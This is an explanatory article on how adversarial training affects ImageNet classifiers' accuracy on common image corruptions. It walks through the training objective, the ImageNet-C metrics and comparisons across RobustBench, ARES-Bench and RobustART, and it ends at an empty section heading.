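# Accuracy of adversarially trained ImageNet models on common image corruptions

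## How adversarial training and corruption accuracy are defined and measured

Adversarial training is a method for making an image classifier resist small changes chosen to mislead it. During training, an algorithm alters each image, within a fixed limit, to raise the classifier's error as much as possible, and the classifier learns from the altered image instead of the original. Photographs can also be corrupted unintentionally, for example by sensor noise, motion blur, fog or heavy compression. Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training raises or lowers a classifier's accuracy on these corrupted photographs. Much of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. A classifier's clean accuracy is its accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 unmodified validation images.

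*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy over a set of corruptions that are not tailored to it. It defines adversarial robustness as accuracy against the most damaging small change that could be tailored to that classifier. These definitions do not imply that improving one kind of robustness improves the other.

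### The training objective

Standard training looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss over the training images. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label $y$ of an image $x$. "Standard" covers any training without adversarial perturbations, including recipes that crop, flip or blend the images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a second optimisation inside this one:

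$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part searches the set $S$ of allowed perturbations for the $\delta$ that most increases the loss on the image. The outer part chooses weights that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data $D$. In nearly all ImageNet work, $S$ is a ball containing every perturbation whose size, under some norm, is at most a radius $\varepsilon$. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) treats $\varepsilon$ as a setting for how insensitive the trained model should be to perturbations. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the objective is the same as in standard training.

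The L-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single value in the image, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$. The L2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. Image files store the red, green and blue intensity of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 255, which classifiers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. An L-infinity radius of 4/255, the usual choice on ImageNet, therefore lets every value rise or fall by up to 4 on the original scale, which is hard to see.

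Radii under the L-infinity and L2 norms are not directly comparable. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing every value by 4/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 length of about 6.1. An L2 radius of 3, another common setting, allows a shift of only about 2/255 when the change is spread evenly. But it also allows a few pixels to change from black to white, which an L-infinity limit of 4/255 rules out.

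### One training step

No formula gives the worst perturbation for a deep network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which tells it for each pixel value whether an increase or a decrease would hurt the classifier. It moves every value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the harmful direction and then projects the result back into the allowed ball:

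$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

Under the L-infinity norm, the projection $\Pi$ clips each pixel value to within the radius of its original value. For example, an attack with a radius of 4 on the 255 scale might start from the original image and take three steps, each two-thirds of the radius. If a pixel value starts at 100 and the first step raises it, it becomes about 102.7. A second step in the same direction would raise it to about 105.3, which is outside the ball, so the projection reduces it to 104. If the gradient has changed sign by the third step, the value ends at about 101.3. Each step updates the other 150,527 values in the same way at the same time. An L2 attack uses the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, instead of its sign, and its projection shrinks the whole perturbation whenever it grows longer than the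 radius.

The algorithm then uses the perturbed images for an ordinary training step. It feeds them to the network with their original labels, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and updates the weights to lower that loss. Each update changes the network slightly, so the algorithm has to run the attack again for the next batch.

Using the gradient at the perturbed image is exactly right if the attack has found the maximum loss, but nobody can be sure of that with a neural network. Mądry and colleagues defended using it anyway with an experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two datasets of very small images. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images. The attack ended in many different places but with very similar losses, which suggested to them that better maxima are hard to find with gradients alone.

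Each attack step requires its own forward and backward pass through the network, so training with a $K$-step attack takes about $K+1$ times as much computation as standard training. ImageNet has more than a million training images, so most runs use only one to three steps. For instance, *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) uses two steps at 4/255.

Testing can use a much stronger attack than training. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust classifiers, measures adversarial accuracy with AutoAttack. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. The result is an upper bound on adversarial accuracy, since a better attack might make the model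 misclassify more images.

### The model families

Five families of network supply most of the evidence.

A ResNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image in successive layers. It adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which makes deep networks trainable. ResNet-50 has 50 layers, and WideResNet-50-2 is a version twice as wide. ConvNeXt is a modernised ResNet that still uses convolutions and lowers the resolution in stages, but borrows several design choices from transformers.

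A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through layers of self-attention, in which every patch can use information from every other. The resolution stays the same throughout. Swin is a hierarchical transformer that restricts attention to local windows and gradually merges patches, so that later layers cover larger areas. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) credit this hierarchy for Swin's strong performance under attack. XCiT is a hybrid that computes attention between feature channels instead of between patches and includes some convolutions.

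The letters T, S, B and L after a model's name stand for tiny, small, base and large. The stem is the part of the network that first takes in the image. ViT and ConvNeXt normally have a patch stem, which splits the image into separate squares. Singh and colleagues replace it with a convolutional stem, a few convolutional layers that shrink the image gradually.

The table gives one adversarially trained member of each family, with the accuracies that Croce and colleagues list in their collection of models.

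| Family | Model | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | ResNet-50 | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ConvNeXt | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 72.72% | 49.46% |
| ViT | ViT-S, convolutional stem | 72.56% | 48.08% |
| XCiT | XCiT-S12 | 72.34% | 41.78% |
| Swin | Swin-B | 76.16% | 56.16% |

These rows are not a fair comparison of the architectures, because Swin-B is about three times as large as any of the others and the training recipes differ considerably. In the same list, a standard ResNet-50 has 76.52% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under attack.

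### The public robust ResNets

Adversarial training on ImageNet takes so much compute that many studies download trained models instead of training their own. These studies often use models from two releases of ResNets.

The older is MadryLab's *robustness*, a Python library released in 2019 by students in Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT. It came with three adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50s: one at L2 radius 3 (57.90% clean accuracy), one at L-infinity radius 4/255 (62.42%) and one at L-infinity radius 8/255 (47.91%). The standard ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 76.13%. The students reused the standard training settings and expected that tuning them would add a few points of adversarial accuracy. An adversarial accuracy means little unless the attack is known. The 4/255 model scores 33.38% in the library's own test, which uses 100 steps of PGD, and 29.22% in RobustBench's, which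 uses AutoAttack.

The larger release accompanied a study by Salman and colleagues, who trained the same networks at many radii to test whether robust models make better starting points for other tasks. They used nine L2 radii, from 0.01 to 5, on ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and WideResNets of double and quadruple width. They used L-infinity radii of 0.5/255, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 on ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the double-width WideResNet. They trained all of these models from scratch for 90 epochs with a three-step attack. As the radius grows, clean accuracy drops slowly at first and then quickly. The ResNet-50 goes from 75.80% with standard training to 73.73% at 0.5/255, 63.86% at 4/255 and 54.53% at 8/255. The release is especially useful for corruption research because the radius varies while everything else stays fixed. The files are now on the model-hosting site Hugging Face as Madry Lab's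 *robust-imagenet-models* (2023). File names there give L-infinity radii in 255ths, so "linf_eps4.0" is the 4/255 model, while the number after "l2_eps" is the actual L2 radius.

### ImageNet-C

The standard test of accuracy on common corruptions is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built by applying 15 synthetic corruptions to the ImageNet validation images. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital. Each is applied at five severities, from barely visible to strong enough to make the image nearly unrecognisable, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the validation set.

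Most of the corruptions imitate specific causes of image degradation. Gaussian noise appears in low light, and impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, can come from bit errors. Defocus blur occurs when a lens is badly focused, and zoom blur occurs when a camera moves quickly towards its subject. Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich varied the corruption within each severity level, so that, for example, no two images have the same fog. They also saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so the noise images have slight compression damage too.

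Under the benchmark's rules, researchers should not train on the 15 test corruptions. They can use four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning. Other kinds of augmentation are allowed, so standard models can differ a lot from one another.

Corruption accuracy, the simplest summary of the results, is the plain average of a model's accuracy over all corruptions and severities. RobustBench reports this average and also evaluates models on ImageNet-3DCC, a newer suite of 12 corruptions based partly on estimated scene depth.

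Results from different papers can differ slightly because of how the images are processed. Until May 2022, *RobustBench* resized and cropped the ImageNet-C images, even though they were already the right size. When its maintainers removed that step, the top two models swapped places. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) also warns that research groups have used slightly different processing for this benchmark.

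### Mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed a different summary. Some corruptions are simply harder than others, and they corrected for this by dividing a model's errors by those of AlexNet, the 2012 convolutional network that serves as a fixed yardstick. With $E_{s,c}$ for the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error (CE) and its mean over the 15 corruptions are

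$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{AlexNet}_{s,c}}, \qquad mCE = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} CE_c$$

Papers usually report both corruption accuracy and mean corruption error (mCE) as percentages. mCE is scaled so that AlexNet scores 100%, and lower is better. Some papers instead report 100 minus mCE, so that higher is better. This score is easily mistaken for an accuracy.

The next table lists AlexNet's error on each corruption, as reported in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), alongside the CE that Hendrycks and Dietterich measured for a standard ResNet-50.

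| Group | Corruption | AlexNet error | ResNet-50 CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian | 88.6% | 80 |
| Noise | Shot | 89.4% | 82 |
| Noise | Impulse | 92.3% | 83 |
| Blur | Defocus | 82.0% | 75 |
| Blur | Glass | 82.6% | 89 |
| Blur | Motion | 78.6% | 78 |
| Blur | Zoom | 79.8% | 80 |
| Weather | Snow | 86.7% | 78 |
| Weather | Frost | 82.7% | 75 |
| Weather | Fog | 81.9% | 66 |
| Weather | Brightness | 56.5% | 57 |
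| Digital | Contrast | 85.3% | 71 |
| Digital | Elastic | 64.6% | 85 |
| Digital | Pixelate | 71.8% | 77 |
| Digital | JPEG | 60.7% | 77 |

A related measure, relative mCE, subtracts the clean error from both the numerator and the denominator, so it measures how much a model's error rises under corruption rather than its total error on corrupted images. The standard ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. This means it is more accurate than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its accuracy drops slightly more from clean to corrupted images. Adversarially trained models start from a lower clean accuracy, so they can lose less accuracy to corruption than a standard model and still classify fewer corrupted images correctly.

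### Converting between accuracy and score

Some studies report corruption accuracy and others report mCE or the corruption score, so the same model can have different figures in different papers, and results must be converted before they can be compared. In the RobustBench tables, AlexNet has a corruption accuracy of 21.12% and a standard ResNet-50 has 39.48%, so their average errors are 78.88% and 60.52%. Dividing the ResNet-50's error by AlexNet's gives an estimated mCE of about 76.7% for the ResNet-50, and therefore a corruption score of about 23.3.

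The estimate exactly matches the 76.7% that Hendrycks and Dietterich published, but this is partly luck. The conversion divides the model's average error by AlexNet's, while mCE divides the errors for each corruption and then averages the 15 ratios. The conversion therefore gives more weight to corruptions on which AlexNet has higher error, whereas mCE weights all 15 equally. For the ResNet-50 column in the table above, the equally weighted mean is 76.9 and the AlexNet-weighted mean is 77.3, so the difference is small.

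Estimating mCE from average error can be less accurate when a model's errors are less even across corruptions. Suppose a test had only two corruptions, brightness and impulse noise. A model with errors of 40% and 80% on them has the same average error, 60%, as a model with errors of 50% and 70%. Dividing that average by AlexNet's average error gives 80.6% for both, but their true mCEs are 78.7% and 82.2%. The second model's mCE is higher because it makes more errors on brightness, where AlexNet's error is lower and each additional point of error therefore raises mCE more. Adversarial training may shift errors between corruption types in this way, so a converted figure for a robust model should be read with a margin of a few points.

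The two scales also have different units. The corruption score is 0 at AlexNet's accuracy and 100 at perfect accuracy. Those two levels are 78.88 points of accuracy apart, so one point of corruption accuracy equals about 1.27 points of score. The corruption gap, meaning the standard model's result minus the adversarially trained model's on the same measure, scales by the same factor, so a gap of 10 points in accuracy is about 12.7 points in score.

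## The case that adversarial training lowers corruption accuracy

Standard networks have nearly always been more accurate on ImageNet-C than adversarially trained networks of the same architecture, often by 5 to 12 points. Researchers have made this comparison many times since 2020, and it is the most direct test of whether adversarial training lowers corruption accuracy.

### Three downloaded models

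Earlier evidence came largely from smaller datasets, and some of it suggested that adversarial training helps. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported that adversarial logit pairing raised robustness on Tiny ImageNet-C, a reduced version of their benchmark. The method trains a network to give similar outputs for an image and its adversarially perturbed copy. Ford and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial robustness and corruption robustness are linked, so improving one should improve the other, but their results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were mixed. Kang and colleagues, working with 100 of ImageNet's classes, found that adversarial training helped against elastic distortion and JPEG compression.

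Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, noted this lack of agreement and tested three networks from other groups on the full ImageNet-C. The ResNet-50 came from Shafahi and colleagues, who had trained it with a method that saves computation by using each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights. The ResNet-152 came from Xie and colleagues, who had added denoising layers to it. The third network was an AlexNet that Shafahi's group had trained against universal perturbations, each of which is a fixed pattern that fools the network on almost any image.

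| Network | Training | Corruption accuracy | Corruption accuracy without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 29.1% | 32.0% |
| ResNet-152 | Standard | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| ResNet-152 | Adversarial | 35.0% | 35.9% |
| AlexNet | Standard | 21.1% | 23.9% |
| AlexNet | Universal adversarial | 22.2% | 23.1% |

Ordinary adversarial training lowered the accuracy of both ResNets by about 10 points. The last column leaves out Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. Rusak and colleagues needed it because their own method trains on noise, which gives it an advantage on those three corruptions. The column is also useful for judging adversarial training, since adversarial perturbations look like faint noise and training on them might help mainly with noise. This was true of the ResNet-152, which nearly matched the standard network on the three noise corruptions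 (31.5% against 33.2% on average), so leaving them out widens the gap from 10 to 12 points. The ResNet-50 lost about as much accuracy on noise as on the other corruptions, so its gap hardly changes.

The AlexNet is the one apparent success. Universal adversarial training raised its average accuracy on the three noise corruptions from 9.9% to 18.5%, but lowered its average on the other twelve.

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 is less accurate than its standard counterpart on 11 of the 15 corruptions, and the ResNet-152 on 12. The drops are by far the largest on fog and contrast. Rusak and colleagues concluded that ordinary L-infinity adversarial training can strongly reduce robustness to common corruptions, and they found the same tendency on MNIST-C, a corrupted set of handwritten digits. They also noted that later work had found adversarial logit pairing ineffective against adversarial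 attacks, which weakens the earlier Tiny ImageNet-C result as evidence for adversarial training.

Their disagreement with Kang and colleagues is less clear-cut than they suggest. The ResNet-152 they cite lost a few points on elastic distortion and JPEG compression, but the adversarially trained ResNet-50 gained 0.2 points on elastic distortion and 2.9 on JPEG, which fits what Kang and colleagues reported.

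Some or all of the 10-point loss may reflect lower accuracy on all images. In a separate test in the same study, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 60.5% clean accuracy and the standard one 75.2%, a difference of 14.7 points. The adversarially trained network therefore loses fewer points to corruption than the standard one, about 31 against 36, but it also keeps a smaller share of its clean accuracy, 48% against 52%.

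In the rest of the study, the loss looks avoidable. Rusak and colleagues took a standard ResNet-50 and continued its training with random Gaussian noise on half of the images in each batch. Its accuracy rose from 39.2% to 49.4% on all corruptions and from 42.3% to 47.1% with the noise corruptions excluded, while clean accuracy stayed at about 76%. They then replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from a second network, which learns the noise distribution that most impairs the classifier. The version that allows neighbouring pixels to vary together reached 50.4% on all corruptions, again with no loss of clean accuracy. So a worst-case search during training does not have to lower corruption accuracy. But we cannot tell from this comparison which feature of ordinary adversarial training lowers it, because the noise methods also differ in starting from a trained network and keeping clean images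 in every batch.

Training on Gaussian noise also made the network slightly more robust to adversarial attacks. Under an L-infinity attack with a radius of 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 pixel scale, accuracy was 18.1% for the standard network and 28.1% for the noise-trained one. The adversarially trained network reached 58.5%, but in these experiments adversarial training lowered accuracy on corruptions.

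Two features of the downloaded models may exaggerate the drop in corruption accuracy. The ResNet-50's corruption accuracies give a corruption score (100 minus mCE) of about 11, while other groups' adversarially trained ResNet-50s score about 15, so this one seems to be a weak example. Xie's ResNet-152 was trained at a larger radius than the usual 4/255. Liu and colleagues give its training radius as 16/255 in their main text and 8/255 in their appendix.

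### The RobustBench corruption leaderboard

RobustBench has a separate ImageNet leaderboard for common corruptions. Croce and colleagues evaluate the submitted models themselves and rank them by plain corruption accuracy. As of May 2026, the leaderboard has 12 entries, six of which appear below with their listed accuracies.

| Rank | Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
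| 1 | DeiT-B, a vision transformer | Designed for corruptions | 81.38% | 67.55% |
| 6 | ResNet-50 | AugMix, which blends augmented copies of an image | 77.34% | 49.33% |
| 9 | ResNet-50 | Stylised images only | 60.08% | 39.92% |
| 10 | ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.72% | 39.48% |
| 11 | WideResNet-50-2 | Adversarial, L-infinity | 68.64% | 36.09% |
| 12 | AlexNet | Standard | 56.24% | 21.12% |

The adversarially trained network, from Salman and colleagues, ranks above only AlexNet. It is 3.4 points behind the standard ResNet-50, even though it is twice as wide and wider networks usually do better. The gap would probably be larger if both networks had the same architecture.

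Results for Salman's ordinary-width ResNet-50 support this. It is not on the corruption leaderboard, but Liu and colleagues measured its corruption score as 14.9, which converts to a corruption accuracy of about 33%. That is 6 to 7 points below the standard ResNet-50, roughly twice the gap on the leaderboard. The conversion seems reliable enough for this purpose, because Liu and colleagues also measured a score of 19.5 for Salman's wide network, which converts to 36.5%, close to the 36.09% on the leaderboard.

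The ninth entry was trained only on stylised versions of the ImageNet pictures, with the textures of paintings in place of the originals. Its clean accuracy is 8.6 points lower than that of Salman's network, but its corruption accuracy is 3.8 points higher. Low clean accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain why the adversarially trained network ranks so low.

This evidence still comes from one model, the only entry trained against L-infinity or L2 perturbations. RobustBench's leaderboard for L-infinity attacks on ImageNet, by comparison, lists 29 robust models. Most of the other entries come from research on corruption robustness, so they unsurprisingly do well.

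The leaderboards also suggest that the result depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the standard network ranks last of 17 entries, with 73.46% accuracy on corrupted images. An adversarially trained network scores 76.78%, although its clean accuracy is 9.5 points lower than the standard network's. Croce and colleagues say that adversarial training helps on average on CIFAR-10's corruptions but considerably lowers accuracy on fog. The claim that adversarial training lowers corruption accuracy is therefore about ImageNet, and results from small images are weak evidence for or against it.

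### ARES-Bench

The broadest comparison is ARES-Bench, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues built to study adversarial and natural robustness together. It covers 55 ImageNet models, including convolutional networks and transformers. Some had standard training on ImageNet alone, while others used pre-training on the larger ImageNet-21K, self-supervised learning (which needs no labels) or adversarial training. Liu and colleagues tested every model against eight attack methods and on ten sets of natural or artificially altered images, including ImageNet-C, for which they report the corruption score.

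Liu and colleagues adversarially trained 12 of the networks themselves: four ResNets (one wide), three ConvNeXts, two ViTs and three Swins. They used an L-infinity radius of 4/255 and a three-step attack. The transformers and ConvNeXts trained for 300 epochs, with strong augmentation, smoothed labels and a running average of the weights. The ResNets trained for 95 epochs with a simpler optimiser. The benchmark also includes seven adversarially trained networks from other groups, among them three XCiTs and the ResNet-152 that Rusak's group had tested.

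Fourteen architectures have both a standard version, trained on ImageNet alone, and an adversarially trained version. The adversarially trained version has the lower corruption score in 13 of them. The exception is ViT-B, whose adversarially trained version scores 2.3 points higher. The table shows one network from each family and lists the wide ResNet separately.

| Network | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, adversarial | Corruption score, standard | Corruption score, adversarial | Corruption gap (score) |
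|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 66.1% | 23.3 | 15.3 | 8.0 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 81.5% | 70.1% | 40.4 | 18.5 | 21.9 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.2% | 76.1% | 50.5 | 36.5 | 14.0 |
| ViT-S | 74.4% | 70.2% | 32.0 | 27.8 | 4.2 |
| XCiT-S | 82.4% | 73.3% | 50.1 | 28.5 | 21.6 |
| Swin-S | 83.2% | 75.8% | 45.1 | 37.1 | 8.0 |

With adversarial training, the ResNet-50's score falls from 23.3 to 15.3, and its corruption accuracy from about 39.5% to 33%. The benchmark includes two more adversarially trained ResNet-50s, one from Salman's group and one from MadryLab, which score 14.9 and 15.0. Three groups trained these networks separately and their scores differ by at most 0.4 points, so chance differences between training runs are very unlikely to explain an 8-point gap.

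The ARES-Bench results also agree with those of Rusak and colleagues where the two studies overlap. In ARES-Bench, the standard ResNet-152 has a corruption score of 30.7 and Xie's adversarially trained version has a score of 17.5. The scores calculated from Rusak and colleagues' accuracies on individual corruptions are 30.7 and about 18.

Some architectures lose more accuracy on corrupted images than on clean ones. ConvNeXt-S loses 7.1 points of clean accuracy, while its 14-point gap in score is equivalent to about 11 points of corruption accuracy. ResNet-50, ViT-S and Swin-S lose slightly less on corrupted images than on clean ones. Lower clean accuracy could therefore account for the whole corruption gap in some families, but not in ConvNeXt.

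The largest gaps in the table are harder to attribute to adversarial training alone. RobustBench lists the three adversarially trained XCiTs as 12-layer networks, but the sizes in ARES-Bench (45, 80 and 180 million parameters) match the 24-layer versions, so the standard XCiTs are probably twice as deep as the adversarially trained ones. The standard WideResNet-50-2 also looks unusually strong. Its clean accuracy is 3.3 points above that of the much deeper standard ResNet-152, which suggests that the WideResNet had a better training recipe.

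Without these four pairs, the adversarially trained version still scores lower in nine of the remaining ten. The average gap falls from 11.8 to 8.3 points of score, or from about 9 to 6.5 points of accuracy. The smaller gap is a better estimate of how much adversarial training lowers performance on this benchmark.

### Why robustness might not carry over

Liu and colleagues attribute the losses to a "huge shift between adversarial noise and natural noise". Part of that shift is a large difference in size. A radius of 4/255 is about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a standard deviation of 0.08 at the mildest severity and 0.38 at the strongest. Even the mildest noise is typically about five times as large as the radius, so nearly all noisy images are far outside the range that adversarial training covers.

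Adversarial perturbations also differ from common corruptions in that they follow the gradient of a particular network on a particular image. Blur and fog don't depend on the network, and they can alter large areas of the picture in a coordinated way.

It was reasonable to expect adversarial training to raise corruption accuracy, because several earlier studies had found that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape and less on texture, and shape should survive many kinds of corruption. ARES-Bench supports the finding about shape. Adversarial training raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 35.4% to 40.3% on ImageNet-R, a set of art, cartoons and other renditions, and from 7.4% to 13.2% on stylised photographs. But its accuracy fell from 17.9% to 9.1% on ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles. Liu and colleagues conclude that the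 shape-based features are real but carry over poorly to many other changes.

They also measured how much fine detail each network needs. They filtered out an image's high frequencies, which carry fine detail such as texture, and then gradually restored them until the network classified the image correctly. The average cutoff was 32.1 for the standard ResNet-50 and 22.8 for the adversarially trained one, so the adversarially trained network needs less fine detail. The cutoff also fell in the other families. But this drop can't explain the corruption losses by itself, because the cutoff also fell for ViT-B (from 28.5 to 21.3), the only network whose corruption score rose.

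Relying on coarse shape may still help when the corruption is severe. As severity increases, the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks levels off, while that of the standard networks keeps falling. Liu and colleagues suggest that severe corruption destroys texture, which adversarially trained networks depend on less. If so, averaging over all five severities hides some of the benefit of adversarial training, although the average still favours the standard networks.

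### Single runs, one radius and public baselines

Most of these results come from a single training run per network, with no estimate of how much the score would vary between runs. The three ResNet-50s agree closely, which suggests that the variation is small for that architecture, but there is no similar comparison for the transformers. The 8-point difference for Swin-S is probably too large to be due to chance, but the differences of 4.2 points for ViT-S and 2.3 points in the other direction for ViT-B could be partly due to it.

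There is also little evidence about other radii. Liu and colleagues trained all 12 of their networks at 4/255, and Xie's ResNet-152 is the only network in the benchmark that they describe as having a larger radius. Its corruption score is 6.9 points below that of their own ResNet-152, which is consistent with larger perturbations lowering corruption accuracy more. However, the two networks also differ in architecture and training recipe. None of these comparisons includes a network trained at a much smaller radius, so they show the effect of adversarial training as researchers usually practise it on ImageNet. A milder version might lower corruption accuracy less or even raise it.

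The choice of standard models is a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues mostly took theirs from public releases instead of training them with the same recipe as the adversarially trained versions. The models in a pair can therefore also differ in augmentation, training length and other settings, which can bias the measured gap in either direction. The strong standard WideResNet-50-2 probably makes adversarial training look worse than it is. The ResNet-50 pair may have the opposite bias, because the adversarially trained model appears to have had stronger augmentation. It still scored 8 points lower than the standard model.

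## The case that adversarial training helps transformers

ViT-B was the only one of fourteen architectures in ARES-Bench whose corruption score rose with adversarial training. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) had already made the broader claim in *RobustART* that adversarial training is "universally effective" for transformers and MLP-Mixers, meaning that it makes them more robust to every type of noise tested. Like a ViT, an MLP-Mixer cuts the image into patches, but it passes information between them through ordinary fully connected layers instead of self-attention.

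### RobustART and its aligned settings

RobustART is a benchmark of how architecture and training techniques affect robustness on ImageNet. Its final version covers 49 published architectures and 11 training techniques, including adversarial training. Tang and colleagues test each network on three types of noise. Adversarial noise comes from attacks, while system noise comes from the slightly different pixel values that programs produce when they decode and resize the same photograph. Natural noise covers four datasets, including ImageNet-C, for which they report the corruption score.

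They trained all the architectures with settings as similar as possible, which they call aligned settings. Every network trained for 100 epochs in batches of 512 images, with smoothed labels and light augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes). The main exception was the optimiser. Convolutional networks used stochastic gradient descent, while transformers and Mixers used AdamW with a much smaller learning rate, because they fail to train otherwise.

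The aligned settings leave out several techniques that ViT recipes normally include, such as dropout, Mixup (which blends pairs of images and their labels) and AutoAugment (which applies combinations of image transformations). Tang and colleagues reasonably left them out because earlier studies had often given strong augmentation to transformers but not to convolutional networks, and then credited the architecture with the resulting robustness.

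But the same settings do not suit every architecture equally well. Liu and colleagues say that RobustART's aligned settings produce weaker models than the best available. The ViTs seem to have been weakened most. In an earlier version of RobustART, the top five of 44 architectures on ImageNet-C were all convolutional and included ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. In ARES-Bench, which mostly uses publicly released models, the standard ViT-B scores 34.3, ahead of both ResNet-101 (29.6) and ResNet-152 (30.7). RobustART's ResNets may have been better than the public ones, but it is more likely that its ViTs were worse, given the light augmentation.

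Tang and colleagues adversarially trained six networks: four convolutional ones (ResNet-50, RegNetX, ShuffleNetV2 and MobileNetV3) and two that split images into patches 16 pixels wide (ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16). They used an L-infinity radius of 8/255, twice the usual radius, and a 20-step attack, which is far more thorough than the one to three steps of most ImageNet runs. Each adversarially trained network has a standard counterpart trained with otherwise identical settings, a control that ARES-Bench lacks.

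The ImageNet-C scores from this experiment appear only in charts, without exact values. The scores of the convolutional networks fell, which agrees with the evidence from ResNets in other studies. The scores of ViT-B/16 and the Mixer rose slightly, but this result comes from only one transformer and one Mixer.

The earlier version of the paper made the stronger claim that adversarial training at a radius of 16/255 "largely improves" both the clean accuracy and the robustness of transformers and Mixers. A large gain in clean accuracy would be surprising at that radius if the network never saw a clean image. The final version reports such a gain at the same radius for a different scheme, which keeps clean images in training, so the earlier claim may have come from that scheme.

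### Half adversarial training

Tang and colleagues call this scheme half adversarial training. Each batch contains clean images and adversarially perturbed copies of the same images, in a ratio of 1 to 1. "Half" therefore describes the share of perturbed images in the batch. It doesn't mean that the radius or the number of attack steps is halved. If both kinds of image count equally in the loss, the objective becomes

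$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The first term is the standard training objective and the second is the full adversarial training objective, so the half scheme directly penalises errors on clean images.

At a radius of 16/255 under the aligned settings, half adversarial training made ViT-B/16 and the Mixer considerably more robust to all three types of noise and raised their clean accuracy. It lowered the clean accuracy of the convolutional networks. Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarial training, used properly, is a special technique for improving transformers and Mixers in general.

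Some of the gain may come from training on more images rather than from the perturbations. The half scheme uses every photograph twice, once clean and once perturbed. Unless the researchers shortened the training to compensate, networks trained this way processed twice as many images as the standard ones over the same number of epochs. ViTs usually need long training, and 100 epochs is short for them (Liu and colleagues used 300), so a standard ViT might also have improved with twice as many images.

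In the same benchmark, dropout, AugMix and pre-training on ImageNet-21K also raised the ImageNet-C score of the ViT or the Mixer by about as much as half adversarial training did, or more. None of them involves an attack. If several unrelated ways of preventing overfitting help about equally, the standard network was probably overfitting, and adversarial perturbations may have no special value for corrupted images.

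Tang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They trained ViT-B/16 again with what they call the optimal ViT settings, which include Mixup and AutoAugment, and compared a version given half adversarial training with a standard version under the same recipe. Half adversarial training again improved robustness to all three types of noise, including on ImageNet-C. The one exception among the natural datasets was ImageNet-O, where the score fell. That dataset tests whether a classifier is less confident about objects outside its categories, so the drop is weak evidence about corruption accuracy.

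This follow-up is the best evidence in RobustART that the benefit holds with a stronger baseline. However, the radius was only 0.5/255, 1/32 of the radius in the first half-training experiment. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers already introduces errors of up to that size. Because the follow-up changed both the recipe and the radius, a gain at 0.5/255 doesn't show that a ViT with a good recipe would also gain at 4/255 or 8/255.

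With the stronger recipe, the network did not converge under full adversarial training. Tang and colleagues suspect that heavily augmented images become too hard to learn when an attack also perturbs them. This can't be a general limit, because Liu and colleagues trained ViT-S and ViT-B on images perturbed at 4/255 with Mixup, random erasing and RandAugment, a simplified relative of AutoAugment, and both networks converged.

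### ViT-S and ViT-B in ARES-Bench

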